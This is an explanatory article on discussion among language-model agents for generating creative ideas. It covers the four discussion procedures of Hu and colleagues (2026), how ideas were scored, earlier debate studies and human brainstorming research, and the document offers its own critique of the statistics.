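# Discussion among language-model agents: when it improves ideas and when it interferes with reasoning

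## What a discussion among language models is, and how ideas are scored

In a multi-agent discussion, several language-model agents propose ideas, read one another's proposals, and criticise or revise them before the group submits one answer. An agent is a running copy of a model with its own instructions, and the agents may run the same model or different ones. Researchers first tried such discussions mainly on arithmetic, factual questions and translation, and later on problems that call for a new idea, such as how to reduce plastic waste. The question is whether discussion leads to better answers than one model gives alone, and under what rules.

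Whether discussion helps depends on the task, the model and the procedure. On open-ended problems, a structured discussion improves the ideas of a standard model, which answers without a long reasoning phase. It does much less for a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent AI systems outperform human teams in creativity*, collected 4,541 ideas from groups of agents and compared four discussion procedures with no discussion. On their creativity score, which runs from 0 to 1, the best and worst conditions differed by 0.096 for GPT-4.1, a standard model, and by only 0.023 for o3, a reasoning model, at its high reasoning setting. (Both are OpenAI models from 2025, since superseded.) On questions with a known answer, discussion often does little better than asking one model the same question several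 times and taking the most common answer. Discussion can also make the agents' ideas more alike or lead the agents to agree on a mistake.

### Turns, agents and personas

A discussion among language models is run by a program that calls a model once for each turn. The model keeps no memory between calls, so the program sends it the task, the agent's instructions and the discussion so far each time. The program adds the model's reply to the record and then calls the next agent. The discussion procedure is the set of rules that determines who speaks, what an agent may do with an idea, and how the group reaches its final answer.

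*Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a simple form of discussion. Each agent first solves the problem alone. The program then pastes the other agents' answers into a new prompt and asks for an updated response, repeating this step for a set number of rounds. In one example, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies. One agent made an algebra error and answered 225 gems in total. Another answered 595, which is correct (175 + 140 + 280). With both solutions in its prompt, the first agent corrected the number of rubies but made a new error with the emeralds and answered 560. In the next round, it accepted 595.

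Agents that run on the same model share what it learned in training, including its gaps and tendencies. They can differ only in their instructions, the text they receive, and the randomness in how the model picks each next word, which experimenters adjust with a setting called temperature. Chen, Tong and colleagues (2026) warn in *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* that interaction among such agents can amplify what they already have in common, so that the group explores the same narrow range of ideas while using more computation.

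Lu, Chen and colleagues (2024) found in *LLM Discussion* that agents with identical prompts often failed to produce divergent answers, even in a lively discussion. A common remedy is to give each agent a persona, which is a character or expertise assigned in its instructions. *LLM Discussion* gave each agent a role, such as "Visionary Millionaire", and reminded it of that role at the start of every round.

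Hu and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 teams with no persona, one shared persona, and a different persona for each agent, using persona descriptions taken from real human participants. Mean creativity was 0.269, 0.258 and 0.267 respectively, and the overall difference was not statistically significant. However, teams with different personas produced less novel and more useful ideas than teams without personas, averaging 0.480 versus 0.541 for novelty and 0.585 versus 0.534 for usefulness. Other personas might have different effects.

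### Open-ended tasks and questions with a known answer

An open-ended task has many possible good answers and no answer key. Hu and colleagues used six such tasks. Four are about real problems: plastic waste, fragile supply chains, educational inequality and staff turnover. The other two are deliberately odd, so that a model's training data is unlikely to contain a ready-made solution. One is about a pandemic that spreads when people say the word "sorry", and the other is about a discovery that singing in the shower for 20 minutes is good for health.

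Results on questions with a known answer may not carry over to tasks like these. When two agents reach the same sum by different routes, their agreement is some evidence that the sum is right, and a discussion that ends with every agent at 595 has succeeded. If every agent ends with the same plan for plastic waste, the group may have dropped a better one. A program can also select a numerical answer by majority vote, but it cannot do this for ideas when no two of them match, so a person or a model has to judge them.

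In the procedure that Du and colleagues introduced, each agent maintains its own answer and checks the answers of the others. Lu and colleagues argue that this suits factual questions but does little to make agents build on one another's suggestions. Answering factual questions and developing ideas do overlap, since an idea that rests on a factual mistake is less useful, and a critic who catches the mistake improves it. But if discussion makes agents better at arithmetic, that is only weak evidence that it also makes them more inventive.

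### Scoring ideas

Without an answer key, researchers need another way to measure quality. The standard method in psychology is the Consensual Assessment Technique, which Teresa Amabile described in 1982. Several judges rate each idea independently, and the researchers check that the ratings agree.

In Hu and colleagues' version, five trained judges rated every idea on a 10-point scale, once for novelty (how original it is compared with other solutions to the same task) and once for usefulness (how practical and feasible it is). The judges did not know whether an idea came from a person or a model. To hide differences in style, the researchers first had GPT-4.1 rewrite every idea as a plain description of about 100 words. This is a weakness, because a paraphrase can lose detail and GPT-4.1 was also one of the competing models. The judges practised on 80 ideas per task, and their later ratings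 agreed well, with a mean reliability coefficient of 0.83 for novelty and 0.75 for usefulness (1 would be perfect).

The researchers then rescaled the scores for each task:

x′ = (x − min) / (max − min)

Here x is an idea's raw score on one dimension, and min and max are the lowest and highest scores that any idea for that task received on that dimension. The creativity score is the product of the two rescaled ratings, novelty × usefulness. An idea with novelty 0.9 and usefulness 0.2 scores 0.18, while an idea with 0.5 on both scores 0.25. An average would reverse the order, giving 0.55 to the first idea and 0.50 to the second. The product penalises an idea that is strong on one dimension and weak on the other, which fits the usual definition of a creative idea as both novel and useful. Because the rescaling depends on the best and worst ideas in the pool, a score of 0.3 in this study is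 not comparable with 0.3 in another.

An average of products is also different from a product of averages:

mean(N × U) = mean(N) × mean(U) + cov(N, U)

The last term, the covariance, is negative when the more novel ideas in a set tend to be less useful. Human teams in the study averaged 0.309 for novelty and 0.569 for usefulness. The product of these averages is 0.176, but the teams' mean creativity score was only 0.151. For the groups of agents, the product was 0.310 and the mean score was 0.297, a smaller shortfall. Both the human teams and the groups of agents therefore showed a trade-off between novelty and usefulness, and it was stronger among the human teams.

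Human judges are slow and expensive, so some researchers use a model as the judge. Lu and colleagues had ChatGPT rate each answer from 1 to 5 for originality and for elaboration (the amount of detail). They also had it count relevant answers and distinct categories, but they give those counts less weight because a model can easily produce long lists. As a check, they added a human study with 42 annotators. Such checks are useful because model judges can be biased. *Encouraging Divergent Thinking in Large Language Models through Multi-Agent Debate* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2023) found that a model judging a debate favoured the side that ran on the same model as itself.

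None of these ratings captures idea diversity, which is a property of a set of ideas and says nothing about how good each one is. Researchers usually measure it with embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, computed so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. One measure is the average distance between all pairs of ideas in the set. Another, the Vendi score, estimates how many truly distinct ideas the set contains. It starts from a table of similarities between every pair of ideas, divides the table by the number of ideas, and computes

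Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the table. Ten copies of one idea score 1, and ten ideas with nothing in common score 10. Chen and colleagues asked five experts to say which of two sets was more diverse. The Vendi score matched the experts in 87% of comparisons and the average pairwise distance in 81%, where guessing would match about half. That is good enough to compare large samples, less so to settle a close case.

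### What research on human brainstorming found

The idea that discussion helps invention is much older than language models. Alex Osborn, an American advertising executive, described brainstorming in his 1953 book *Applied Imagination*. He told groups to produce as many ideas as possible, welcome wild ones, combine and improve each other's suggestions, and withhold criticism. He later claimed that people who followed these rules could think up twice as many ideas in a group as alone.

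Experiments, however, have mostly found that people produce more ideas when they work separately. The usual test compares a talking group to a "nominal group", which is the same number of people working separately. The experimenter pools the nominal group's ideas, counting duplicates once. *Productivity Loss In Brainstorming Groups* (Diehl and Stroebe, 1987) lists 22 such experiments. In 18 of them, the separate workers produced more ideas. The other four, all with groups of two, showed no difference.

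Diehl and Stroebe then looked for the cause, and their fourth experiment gave the clearest result. Groups of four students had 15 minutes to suggest ways of reducing unemployment in Germany. Groups that talked face to face produced about 56 different ideas on average, against 106 for students who worked separately. In two other conditions, students sat in separate rooms and could speak only when lights showed that nobody else was speaking. They produced about 38 ideas if they could hear one another and 46 if they could not. When the experimenters told students to ignore the lights, the figure rose to about 103. Each condition had only three groups, so the exact numbers are rough, but the gap is very large. Waiting for a turn was enough to cause most of the loss, an effect known as production blocking.

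The evidence on quality is less consistent. In their first experiment, Diehl and Stroebe found no difference in average originality or feasibility between the ideas of talking groups and those of separate workers, though separate workers had more good ideas because they had more ideas altogether. Mullen, Johnson and Salas (1991), in *Productivity Loss in Brainstorming Groups*, combined the results of earlier studies and found that talking groups generally did worse in both quantity and quality, and that the loss was greater in larger groups.

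A practical response was the nominal group technique, in which people meet despite its name. *How to use the nominal group and Delphi techniques* (McMillan, King and Tully, 2016) describes its four stages: participants write down ideas in silence, present them one by one, clarify them together, and vote.

Production blocking has no direct counterpart among language models. Agents can write at the same time, and an agent that waits for its turn does not lose its ideas, because the record contains every word. The comparison with nominal groups still applies. In the no-discussion baseline of Hu and colleagues, several agents generate and rate ideas without talking and then submit the top-rated one, much as a nominal group would. In the single-agent baseline, by contrast, one model answers once, so there is no pool of ideas to choose from.

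### The origins of debate in 2023

Two papers from May 2023 established debate among language models, a form of discussion in which agents see one another's answers and arguments and may revise their own. Du and colleagues used debate to try to reduce factual errors and improve reasoning. Accuracy on arithmetic problems was 67.0% for a single agent, 69.0% for a majority vote among agents that did not debate, and 81.8% for three copies of ChatGPT after two rounds of debate. On school mathematics, the corresponding figures were 77.0%, 81.0% and 85.0%. Debate's advantage over voting is clear for arithmetic, but for school mathematics it is about the size of the reported error margins. In some cases the group reached the right answer even though every agent began with a wrong one. The researchers also noticed that the agents were rather "agreeable", and that prompts that made them more stubborn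 led to longer debates and better final answers.

Liang and colleagues observed that once a model had settled on an answer, asking it to reflect rarely produced a new line of thought, even when the answer was wrong. They called this "degeneration of thought". To counter this, they had one agent argue for an answer, instructed a second to disagree, and used a third as a judge to decide after each round whether the debate could stop. One test question asks how many times a circle revolves as it rolls once around another circle with three times its radius. The correct answer is four, although three is tempting, and the agents reached it through debate but not through self-reflection. On 200 trick questions of this sort, debate raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 26.0% to 37.0%, while sampling and voting reached 29.5%.

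Liang and colleagues' paper has "divergent thinking", the production of many different ideas, in its title, but its two main tests were trick arithmetic and the translation of ambiguous Chinese sentences, which both have right and wrong answers. They measured divergence as the difference between one candidate translation and the next. Their results show that debate can move a model off its first answer, but not whether it yields a wider or better set of ideas. In 2024, Lu and colleagues studied open-ended tasks, such as thinking of other uses for a fork, and Hu and colleagues later compared several discussion procedures on the same problems.

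## How the open, instructed, iterative and progressive procedures work

Hu and colleagues compared four discussion procedures, which they call open discussion, instructed discussion, iterative refinement and progressive improvement. AI teams, unlike human teams, need guidance on how to collaborate, according to *AI teams significantly outperform human teams at creative problem-solving*, a profile of the project by the Cambridge Centre for Data-Driven Discovery (C2D3), which helped fund the work. At a minimum, a program has to determine which agent speaks next and when the discussion ends. The four procedures do this differently, and they also differ in what they let agents do with one another's ideas.

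### Tasks, teams and conditions

The agents worked on the six tasks described above, from plastic waste to singing in the shower. Every prompt ended with the same instruction, which told the agent that it was working with others on one creative idea and that the idea should be novel and useful. The prompts therefore gave the agents the judging criteria from the start.

A condition in this study is one combination of settings. Hu and colleagues varied the number of agents (three or six), their personas, the discussion procedure, its length, and the order of speaking. They also varied whether the agents drafted and rated some ideas before the discussion began. They tested 71 combinations, which is far fewer than all the possible ones, and spread them unevenly over the procedures:

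| Procedure | Conditions | Agents per team | Ideas drafted and rated beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 8 | 3 or 6 | Always |
| Open | 8 | 3 | Never |
| Instructed | 35 | 3 or 6 | In 25 of 35 |
| Iterative | 12 | 3 or 6 | In 8 of 12 |
| Progressive | 8 | 3 or 6 | Always |

This unevenness makes the procedures harder to compare. For example, teams in open discussion always started with nothing, while teams in progressive improvement always started with a set of rated ideas. A difference between their results could come from the discussion itself or from the rated ideas.

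GPT-4.1 teams ran under all 71 conditions. The other three model set-ups ran only with three agents who each had a different persona, which leaves 27 conditions. (Hu and colleagues give the number as 26 in one place, but their list of conditions contains 27, and only 27 fits their total number of ideas.) The totals work out if each team type tackled each task five times per condition:

- GPT-4.1: 71 conditions × 6 tasks × 5 runs = 2,130 ideas
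- The other three set-ups: 3 × 27 conditions × 6 tasks × 5 runs = 2,430 ideas

That makes 4,560 team ideas. Single agents produced another 180, which gives the total of 4,740 that Hu and colleagues report. They then removed duplicates and ideas that at least three of the five judges had marked as irrelevant to the task. This left 4,541 team ideas and 179 single-agent ideas.

For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 462 people, mainly through university mailing lists and a participant pool at Cambridge Judge Business School. The participants worked in 74 teams of three and 40 teams of six. Each team was given three of the six tasks and submitted one solution for each within 12 minutes. The teams produced 342 ideas, of which 341 were valid. The participants were 28 years old on average, and just over half were students. They are a reasonable sample of educated volunteers, but they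 don't represent people who solve such problems for a living.

Hu and colleagues pre-registered their study on 2 May 2025, publicly recording what they would measure and how they would analyse it before they collected any data. Pre-registration is especially useful in a study with 71 conditions, where a researcher who kept looking would probably find a favourable comparison by chance. The plan named the judges' creativity ratings as the outcome and listed the settings to vary, including the procedure, the number of agents and the choice of model. It classed the analysis of the language in the discussions as exploratory.

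Within each task, all five judges rated the human and model ideas mixed together in the same random order. If an ordinary idea looks worse right after a brilliant one, all five would tend to mark it down. The random order makes this equally likely to happen to human and model ideas.

Agents in a discussion tend to present an idea as a change to the previous one. When GPT-4.1 rewrote the ideas before the rating, it also had to remove this framing. If a text proposed to "evolve" one thing into another, GPT-4.1 had to describe only the final version. The judges therefore rated the end product of a discussion and had little chance to see how the team had reached it.

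### The models

The four set-ups were teams of GPT-4.1, o3 at low reasoning effort, o3 at high effort, and a mix of models. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning best practices* describes reasoning models such as o3 as "planners" suited to complex or ambiguous problems, and GPT models such as GPT-4.1 as faster, cheaper "workhorses" suited to well-defined tasks. Finding one good idea about educational inequality is closer to the first kind of problem, so GPT-4.1 had more to gain from help.

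Reasoning effort is a setting that controls how much a reasoning model thinks before it answers. According to OpenAI's documentation, low effort saves time and tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes), while at high effort the model thinks more completely. Developers pay for the reasoning tokens but cannot read them. In a team of o3 agents, each agent therefore sees the others' proposals and any reasons they gave, but not their longer private reasoning or the alternatives they considered and dropped there.

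The mixed teams combined three reasoning models, o3 (at its default effort), DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. No team combined GPT-4.1 with a reasoning model, so the study cannot show whether a weaker model gains from working with a stronger one. The researchers set the temperature to 1.0 for models that had that setting.

The experiment will soon be difficult to repeat exactly because OpenAI is scheduled to remove o3 from its standard API on 11 December 2026 and GPT-4.1 on 14 January 2027.

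### The no-discussion baseline

In the no-discussion baseline, each agent writes candidate ideas for the task. All the agents then rate every idea from 1 to 10 for creativity, with instructions to consider both novelty and usefulness. The idea with the highest mean rating becomes the team's answer without revision.

The agents may still influence one another while they write. Hu and colleagues used two versions of this step. In the "nominal" version, agents write without seeing one another's ideas, as in the nominal groups of brainstorming research. In the "interactive" version, an agent sees the ideas that others have already written and is instructed to produce something different. Six of the eight baseline conditions are interactive. The step is always interactive when it precedes a discussion.

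The "no discussion" baseline therefore still has several agents, several ideas and a vote on the best one, but no discussion after the first ideas. If a discussion procedure does better than this baseline, the improvement must come from what the agents do after the first vote or from differences in how the ideas began. A comparison with the single-agent baseline is much less specific, because it also includes the effect of having several ideas and a vote.

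The agents use their ratings to choose which idea the team submits, and the human judges score only that idea. If the agents give a good idea a low rating, it never appears in the results.

### Open discussion

Open discussion has the fewest rules. The agents receive the task and talk for 30 turns, or 60 in the longer conditions. The program sets the speaking order, usually by fixed rotation and sometimes at random. On each turn, an agent can suggest something new, develop or object to an earlier suggestion, or change the subject.

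After the last turn, the program picks one agent at random and prompts it to combine the whole discussion into a single coherent idea of 80 to 100 words. Hu and colleagues meant this step to imitate the end of a human brainstorming session, when the group decides what to propose.

The agents never vote. The one that writes the summary can ignore a suggestion that everyone else liked, and the others have no chance to object. It is also told to synthesise, so it may blend several suggestions where a vote would have picked the best one. Condensing 30 turns into 100 words can easily lose what was original in individual suggestions.

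Open discussion is the closest of the four procedures to Osborn's rules for brainstorming, which Hu and colleagues used to guide the design of their conditions. Osborn told groups to withhold criticism, and open discussion doesn't require agents to evaluate anything, whereas instructed discussion and iterative refinement both involve a judgement at every turn.

### Instructed discussion

In instructed discussion, the team always has one current idea. It is either the top-rated idea from the drafting step or, where there was no such step, an idea that an agent writes at the start. The agent whose turn it is must then choose one of three actions:

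- **Agree:** accept the current idea without changes.
- **Modify:** write out a revised version and give a reason. The instructions require a major improvement and rule out small edits.
- **Replace:** put a different idea in its place and give a reason.

The discussion ends when all the agents agree on the current idea or when the turns run out, and that idea becomes the team's answer. Each agent can keep the discussion going by refusing to agree, but it cannot protect an idea, because the next agent can change or replace it.

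Hu and colleagues published excerpts from two GPT-4.1 discussions on plastic waste that show how this works. One began with a network of small recycling hubs in apartment buildings. Later agents added public workshops, then turned the scheme into a citywide game, a televised contest and a "World Plastic Championship". The agents accepted the last version, a relay in which cities pass ideas to one another.

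The other discussion began with a programme that gives people digital credits for their plastic waste. The next versions were tokens recorded on a blockchain, packaging with embedded chips, and a DNA-based tag in every plastic item. One agent agreed to the tag, but the next did not and proposed neighbourhood factories that turn plastic into building materials. Another agent then suggested floating gardens whose plants and microbes consume plastic, and the discussion ended in agreement on that idea.

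The agents labelled all these changes "Modify", although a floating garden has almost nothing in common with a DNA tag. The same label covered steady development in one discussion and a series of fresh starts in the other. The boundary between modifying an idea and replacing it is loose in practice, so a count of the labels would be a poor measure of how much the ideas changed.

In one of several variations, used in 15 of the 35 instructed conditions, agents were not allowed to agree during the first 30 rounds, and the limit rose to 60 rounds. This prevents a team from immediately accepting its first idea, which it might otherwise have done, given how "agreeable" Du and colleagues had found their debating agents.

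In five other conditions, agents had a replacement pool of the ideas that had come second to sixth in the first vote. An agent that wanted to replace the current idea could use one from the pool, and the program then removed that idea from the pool. If the pool was empty or the condition had no pool, the agent wrote a new idea.

Seven conditions used a hand-raising rule to decide who spoke next. Before each turn, every agent that had not yet agreed rated its wish to speak from 1 to 7, based on how much it thought it could add. The agent with the highest rating spoke. This resembles a human meeting, including the risk that the most confident participant speaks most.

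### Iterative refinement

Iterative refinement also keeps one current idea, but the agents choose it through ratings. On each turn, one agent writes a new idea meant to be more creative than the existing ones. All the agents then rate the new idea, the current idea and a limited number of recent ideas for creativity, from 1 to 10. The idea with the highest rating becomes the current idea for the next turn.

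Suppose a team of three agents is working on plastic waste. The current idea is a refundable deposit on food packaging, and one agent proposes using unclaimed deposits to pay for school trips. On the next turn, another agent proposes taxing packaging by weight. Suppose also that the program averages the agents' ratings, as it does in the no-discussion baseline. The ideas and ratings in this example are invented.

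| Idea (invented) | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Mean | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refundable deposit (current idea) | 7 | 6 | 7 | 6.67 | Loses its place |
| Deposits that fund school trips | 8 | 7 | 6 | 7.00 | Becomes the current idea |
| Tax by weight (next turn) | 6 | 7 | 6 | 6.33 | Does not replace it |

The school-trips idea wins with a total score of 21 against 20. Agent 3 preferred the original deposit but has no veto. In instructed discussion it could have refused to agree, whereas here a higher average is enough for an idea to win.

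On the next turn, the tax scores 6.33, so the school-trips idea stays on top if the agents still rate it at 7.00. It has now come top twice in a row. A team of three stops when the same idea has come top three times in a row, so one more win would end the run. A team of six needs six wins in a row. If no idea wins enough times in a row, the run stops after 30 turns.

The plain deposit can return as long as it remains among the recent ideas, because the agents rate those ideas again each turn and may score them differently after seeing the alternatives. If they gave the deposit 8, 7 and 7, its mean of 7.33 would beat the school-trips idea's 7.00. The deposit would become the current idea again, and the count of consecutive wins would start over. The ability to return to an earlier idea is the main formal difference from instructed discussion, where agents have no list of earlier ideas to choose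 from.

The word "refinement" is a little misleading, since a candidate may be a small variation on the current idea or something entirely different. The agents keep it only if they think it is more creative than the current idea, so the procedure depends heavily on how well a model can recognise creativity. If the agents consistently overrate a certain kind of proposal, such as products with sensors and an app, repeated selection will favour that kind.

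### Progressive improvement

Progressive improvement separates searching for new ideas from making them practical. It follows an old distinction in psychology between divergent thinking, which generates possibilities, and convergent thinking, which narrows them down and develops them.

The agents first draft and rate ideas in the usual way. Each agent then writes five radically novel ideas, inspired by the top-rated ones but different from them. Its instructions are to put novelty before usefulness, look for fundamental changes of approach, and avoid merely combining existing ideas. Three agents produce 15 ideas in this step, and six produce 30.

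Next, the agents rate these ideas on novelty alone. A rating for overall creativity would penalize a novel but impractical idea before anyone had tried to fix it. Each agent then revises the most novel ideas to make them more useful while preserving what made them new.

One risk of this procedure is that some novel ideas can't be fixed. If the most original proposal for the "sorry" pandemic depends on an impossible device, an agent can make it practical only by removing the device, which may also remove the novelty. Hu and colleagues tell the agents to preserve the core novelty, but a single round of revision gives them little chance to try again.

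In progressive improvement, agents read, rate and revise one another's ideas but do not reply to one another turn by turn, so Hu and colleagues left it out of their analysis of how conversations move from one subject to another. They do not specify how the team picks its final answer from the revised ideas.

### The procedures compared

| Procedure | What agents may see | Can an idea be discarded? | Can earlier ideas return? | Who chooses the final idea? |
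|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | Others' ideas while writing (interactive version) or only when rating (nominal version) | Yes, all but the top-rated one | No, the vote is final | All agents, by mean rating |
| Open | The discussion | Only informally, if agents or the summary ignore it | Yes, any agent can bring one up | One random agent, which writes a summary |
| Instructed | The current idea and, in some conditions, a pool of five alternatives | Yes, any agent can replace it | No formal way back for a former current idea | All agents, if they agree; otherwise the last current idea stands |
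| Iterative | The current idea, the new candidate and recent ideas | Yes, if another idea gets a higher rating | Yes, while still among the recent ideas | All agents, by repeated rating |
| Progressive | The top-rated first ideas, then the most novel new ones | Yes, if its novelty rating is too low | No stage for bringing one back | Agents choose a shortlist by novelty; Hu and colleagues do not specify the last step |

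The procedures also differ in how many model calls they need to produce one idea. In a team of three, an open discussion of 30 turns takes 31 calls, including the summary. Each turn of iterative refinement takes about four calls, one to write the candidate and three for the agents' ratings, so a run that lasts 30 turns needs about 120. Progressive improvement needs about 15 if each agent makes one call per step, although each call has to produce more text.

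## The case that structured discussion produces better ideas

A standard model asked for a creative idea tends to give a sensible but familiar one. Structured discussion may move the model past that first answer by requiring agents to propose alternatives, compare them and rebuild the best one. On this view, the benefit comes from these steps, and conversation alone is not enough.

The best evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' GPT-4.1 teams, because the same model worked on the same tasks under every procedure and people judged the ideas.

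### GPT-4.1 results by procedure

The scores below are for teams of three agents with different personas, the one kind of team that ran with every model.

| Procedure | Ideas | Novelty | Usefulness | Creativity score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No discussion | 60 | 0.313 | 0.674 | 0.212 |
| Open | 120 | 0.342 | 0.658 | 0.224 |
| Instructed | 450 | 0.486 | 0.586 | 0.277 |
| Progressive | 59 | 0.483 | 0.620 | 0.296 |
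| Iterative | 120 | 0.613 | 0.528 | 0.308 |

Iterative refinement scored 45% higher than no discussion. It nearly doubled novelty, from 0.313 to 0.613, but lowered usefulness from 0.674 to 0.528. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the purpose. For example, a city council that wants a plastic-waste scheme it can start next month might still prefer the ideas from teams that did not discuss.

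The creativity score is novelty multiplied by usefulness, so for a given total it is higher when the two ratings are closer together, and some of the gain could come from balance alone. Without discussion, average novelty and usefulness add up to 0.987. If discussion had only traded usefulness for novelty point for point, the best result would have been an even split of about 0.494 each, for a score of about 0.244. Iterative refinement reached 0.308, so it must have done more than trade one rating for the other. The procedures also rank in the same order when the two ratings are averaged instead of multiplied, from 0.494 with no discussion to 0.571 with iterative refinement.

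Open discussion, in which agents could say whatever they liked for at least 30 turns, barely helped. Its lead of 0.012 over no discussion is smaller than the standard error of that difference, about 0.013. Hu and colleagues report the gain as statistically significant (p = 0.021), but that value matches a different test in their regression, of whether open discussion helped GPT-4.1 more than it helped the mixed-model teams. This supports the view that the rules of a discussion matter more than the talking itself.

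The gaps do not seem to come from the head start that some teams got by drafting and rating ideas before the discussion. Instructed and iterative teams ran both with and without this step, so its effect can be estimated. In a regression covering all the models, drafting ideas beforehand changed the creativity score by only 0.001 (standard error 0.004).

The amount of text doesn't explain the differences either. Hu and colleagues added total token count to a regression on 4,120 ideas from teams that held a discussion. Token count had no detectable relation to creativity, and the differences between procedures remained. Compared with progressive improvement, iterative refinement scored 0.016 higher and open discussion scored 0.030 lower. These figures cover all the models, so they differ from the GPT-4.1 gaps in the table.

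A single GPT-4.1 agent averaged 0.253, higher than the no-discussion teams, so the benefit of discussion is smaller if a single agent is the fair baseline. Across all models and procedures, the groups of agents beat the human teams, 0.297 to 0.151, but single agents beat them too, so this gap doesn't show that discussion helps.

### Settings that made little difference

Larger teams and longer conversations did not produce better ideas, which suggests that discussion does not help by adding more voices or more time. The rows on personas and team size cover GPT-4.1 only, and the others combine all the models.

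| Setting | Comparison | Creativity score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personas | Different personas or none | 0.267 and 0.269 | No significant difference |
| Team size | Six agents or three | 0.271 and 0.280 | No significant difference |
| Length | 60 turns instead of 30 | 0.006 lower | No significant difference |
| Forced length | No agreement in the first 30 rounds | 0.0002 higher | No significant difference |
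| Spare ideas | Pool of five or no pool | 0.308 and 0.311 | No significant difference |
| Speaking order | Fixed rotation instead of random order | 0.003 lower | No significant difference |
| Speaking order | Agents bid to speak instead of random order | 0.015 lower | Slightly worse (p = 0.003) |
| Drafting | Agents cannot see others' ideas instead of seeing them | 0.033 lower | Worse (p = 0.008) |

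Some of these settings changed novelty and usefulness in opposite directions, so the effects cancelled out. Ideas from six agents were more novel than ideas from three (0.511 against 0.479) but less useful (0.558 against 0.606). Personas shifted the balance towards usefulness. Hu and colleagues suggest that an agent with a persona looks for a solution that suits its role, which makes the result more realistic and less surprising. In human teams, by contrast, groups of six produced ideas that were somewhat less novel and more useful than those from groups of three, with no significant change in overall creativity.

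Teams that had to continue for at least 30 rounds did not produce better ideas. Agreeing too soon, a common worry about agents, therefore does not seem to have been what limited these teams, at least on tasks of this kind.

Access to ideas the team had set aside made no difference for any model. GPT-4.1 teams scored 0.275 both with and without them. An agent that needs a different idea can apparently write one that is just as good.

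Bidding to speak was the only speaking rule that did harm, and the harm was small, about a sixth of the gap between iterative refinement and no discussion. Hu and colleagues suspect that the rule gives confident agents more turns and so reduces exploration. An agent bids by rating how much its next idea will add, and the procedure never checks whether that prediction was right.

The drafting result, based on 240 ideas from teams that held no discussion, favours interaction. Teams whose agents could see one another's drafts submitted more creative ideas than teams whose agents drafted separately, mainly because the ideas were more novel. In experiments with people, working separately was usually better. A likely reason for the difference is that copies of one model often write similar things when given the same task, and each can avoid this only if it can see what the others have written.

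### Conversations as paths

Hu and colleagues also investigated why some discussions end in better ideas than others. They computed an embedding for every turn in 3,574 conversations, treated each conversation as a path from one embedding to the next, and measured nine features of each path. Three features are central to their explanation. In the formulas, eᵢ is the embedding of turn i, ē is the average of all the turn embeddings (the centre of the conversation), n is the number of turns, and cos is the cosine similarity, which is close to 1 when two texts have nearly the same meaning.

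Global coherence = (1/n) Σ cos(eᵢ, ē)

Path length = Σ [1 − cos(eᵢ, eᵢ₊₁)]

Semantic spread = standard deviation of the distances ‖eᵢ − ē‖

Global coherence is high when every turn stays close to one theme. Path length is the sum of the distances between consecutive turns. Semantic spread is meant to measure how widely the turns scatter around their centre.

An invented example shows how the measures differ. Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, so each turn is a direction on a flat page, and three turns point to 0°, 60° and 120°. The centre lies at 60°, so global coherence is (0.5 + 1 + 0.5) / 3, or 0.67. Path length is 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. If the agents raise the same three ideas in the order 0°, 120°, 60°, coherence and spread stay the same, but path length rises to 2. Three turns at 0°, 10° and 20° would have a coherence of 0.99, because they are all about nearly the same thing.

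Across the 3,574 conversations, lower coherence, greater spread and shorter paths were associated with more creative ideas. Hu and colleagues call this pattern efficient exploration, meaning that the agents cover varied ground without moving back and forth much. Human teams also had better ideas when their discussion ranged widely but, unlike the agents, they did better when each remark followed smoothly from the one before.

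The two GPT-4.1 discussions of plastic waste illustrate the idea. One changed subject repeatedly and ended with floating gardens. Its global coherence was 0.91 standard deviations below the average conversation's, and its final idea had a creativity score of 0.551, based on the judges' ratings. The other steadily developed a single scheme into a relay between cities. Its coherence was 2.20 standard deviations above average, and its final idea scored 0.090. An appendix table swaps the two discussions' scores, evidently by mistake, since the main text and a figure both match the higher score with the floating gardens.

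Two conversations out of thousands are weak evidence, and the difference between these two has a simpler explanation. A garden whose plants and microbes consume plastic would remove plastic waste, whereas a relay that passes ideas from city to city is only a way to look for solutions. The judges may have marked the relay down for that reason, regardless of how narrow the conversation behind it was.

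For a better test of the pattern, Hu and colleagues fitted a series of regressions across all the conversations, each with more controls than the last. The coefficients below give the change in creativity, in standard deviations, when a feature rises by one standard deviation and the other variables stay fixed.

| | Path features only | Task added | Model added | Procedure added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
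| Global coherence | −0.515 | −0.400 | −0.141 | −0.120 |
| Semantic spread | 0.284 | 0.227 | 0.081 | 0.029 |
| Path length | −0.122 | −0.122 | −0.070 | −0.079 |
| Variance explained | 8.6% | 17.6% | 22.3% | About 24% |

All nine path features together explain 8.6% of the variance in creativity. For GPT-4.1, the language model that gained most from structure, they explain 6.4%. Hu and colleagues give more prominence to 32.6%, which they describe in places as the share that path features predict. But that figure comes from a statistical model that also includes the task, the language model and the procedure. The task alone makes a large difference, since ideas about singing in the shower scored much lower than ideas about educational inequality whatever the agents did.

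Once the regression includes the procedure, the coefficient for semantic spread falls to 0.029, with a standard error of 0.026, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. This counts against spread as the cause of better ideas, because if it were the cause, teams with wider-ranging discussions should still have done better than other teams with the same model and procedure. Lower coherence and shorter paths still went with better ideas, but the coefficient for coherence fell to less than a quarter of its original size.

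The measures also have weaknesses. Semantic spread is the standard deviation of the turns' distances from the centre, so a conversation whose turns all lie equally far from the centre has a spread of zero, even if they lie in completely different directions. Path length is a sum and tends to grow with the number of turns, so the link between short paths and good ideas may partly reflect discussions that reached a good idea early and stopped. With a larger embedding model, the coefficients had the same signs, but those for coherence and spread were a little over half as large (−0.211 and 0.131, controlling for task).

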